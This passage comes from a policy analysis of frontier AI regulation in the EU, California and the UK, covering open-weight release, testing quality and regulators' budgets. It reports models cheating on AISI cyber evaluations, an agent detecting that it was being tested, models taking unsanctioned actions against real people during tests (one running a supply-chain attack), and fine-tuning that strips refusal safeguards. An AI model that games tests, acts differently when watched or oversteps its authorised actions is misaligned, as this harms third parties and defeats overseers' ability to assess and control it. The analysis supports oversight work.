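- *EU:* The AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation duties, but not if they pose systemic risk. For those models, the provider's notice to the Commission gives the AI Office a chance to ask questions before the weights are public and, in an urgent case, to consider an interim order.
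- *SB 1047:* A developer could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe how its tests addressed modifications that other people might make later.
- *SB 53:* The duties are the same as for any other new model. A framework that promised never to publish weights above a certain capability would be enforceable, but the law does not require such a promise.
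- *UK:* A developer has no specific duty before release.

The EU's approach looks strongest because it lets officials act in time. But it depends on a notice that a distilled model below the compute threshold would not trigger, and on an interim power that a court might reject.

SB 1047 would have dealt better with modified versions of a model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it complies. Under the EU's one-third rule, a person who does this with a small amount of compute does not become a provider. SB 1047 would have extended the original developer's duties to that version, giving the developer a reason to test how easily others could remove the safeguards.

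A stronger safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* summarises an October assessment of this method in open-weight protein models, which are used to study or design proteins. AISI found the filtering effective and selective, but fine-tuning might undo it. Testing the model only as released could therefore make it look safer than it is. A useful assessment would have to include an attempt to teach the model the missing material.

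Open release lets regulators test a model without anyone's permission. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, published a joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model in July and found that it trailed leading closed American models on cyber capability. Outside researchers can examine the same weights to check the officials' conclusions. The drawback is that the public gets the model as soon as the testers do.

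Lawmakers could require developers to offer the most capable models only through their own servers for the first few months. Regulators and outside testers could then look for dangerous abilities while the developer could still withdraw the model. Researchers and small companies would have to wait for the weights, and a developer outside the law's jurisdiction could ignore the rule. The delay would protect hospitals and power companies only if they used the time to secure their systems. The committee observes that finding flaws with AI helps essential services only when somebody can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes.

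### Are the tests good enough?

The ten gaps concern legal powers, duties and protections. AISI's research suggests that a regulator with all of these powers could still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

In July, the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats in these tests when it reaches the goal by a route the designers did not intend, such as by finding the answer instead of carrying out the attack. Cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, or hide a skill if the model takes a shortcut and never attempts the difficult part. An evaluator has to read the record of each attempt to know which happened, and a single test may involve thousands.

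The result also depends on how much computing power the agent may use, which standard evaluations limit. AISI found that raising these limits changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier capabilities appeared to improve. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks on a budget of $100 per task and 60 percent on a budget of $1,000. A company whose framework required extra safeguards at 50 percent could avoid them by testing with the smaller budget, even though a well-funded attacker would use the larger one.

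The statutes leave such choices to the developer or the evaluator. SB 1047 would have helped a little by requiring test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, because an auditor could have seen the budget used and tried a larger one.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. In April, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation running the test and one of the human operators, and inferred when some of AISI's research had taken place. A model that can detect that a government institute is testing it might behave better than it would for an ordinary customer. The AI Office can require a provider to switch off its logs so that the company can't see a test, but this doesn't stop the model from detecting it.

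Testing can itself cause harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) summarises AISI's disclosure in August that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. AISI changed its evaluation protocols and said the incident pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". In October it published an update on its new security measures and remaining work. It also published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one made through software or suppliers that the target relies on).

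This complicates the case for a legal right of access. If the AI Office or a new British regulator begins testing models' hacking skills, it will need an environment at least as secure as the one AISI is now building. AISI had an incident despite about three years of experience. A new authority could reduce the risk by using AISI's methods or by testing on the developer's own systems, though the Hugging Face attack began on a developer's systems.

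AISI's October guidance addresses some of these problems, but companies can ignore it. Legislators could require developers to follow recognised methods and let an expert body update those methods, since any method fixed in a statute would soon be out of date. SB 1047's Board of Frontier Models could have approved guidance of this kind. In Europe, the Code's reference to the state of the art could serve the same purpose if the AI Office published what it considers a valid test.

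### The regulators' own resources

The ten gaps also don't include lack of money, although the business committee says the government cannot manage AI safety without the right skills. The EHRC's budget was £17.1 million in 2012 and had not changed when Stephenson gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. She described this as a 35 percent cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review, but she said it had not done so with the EHRC.

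This evidence needs some caution, since any agency would like a bigger budget. It is more convincing because Stephenson did not also ask for more powers. She explained that the EHRC already has the power to examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate, and mainly lacks the capacity to do it. A new statute without new money would give a regulator in that position duties it could not carry out.

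Ofcom is better equipped, with about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. But it estimates that the Online Safety Act covers around 150,000 services, or about 2,500 for each specialist. A frontier regulator would supervise far fewer companies, though each would need much closer attention.

The regulators also described gaps in their remits that a frontier AI law might not fill. Breeze said Ofcom's online safety rules do not clearly cover some AI chatbots and image generators. Malcolm said people have a right to have their personal data deleted, but companies cannot simply delete it from a trained model, so they have to rely on blocks and filters. He also said it can be hard to tell where in a supply chain an automated decision takes place, or even whether it takes place in the UK. A law that covered only catastrophic risks from a handful of developers would leave the ICO and Ofcom to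 resolve these questions under their existing powers.
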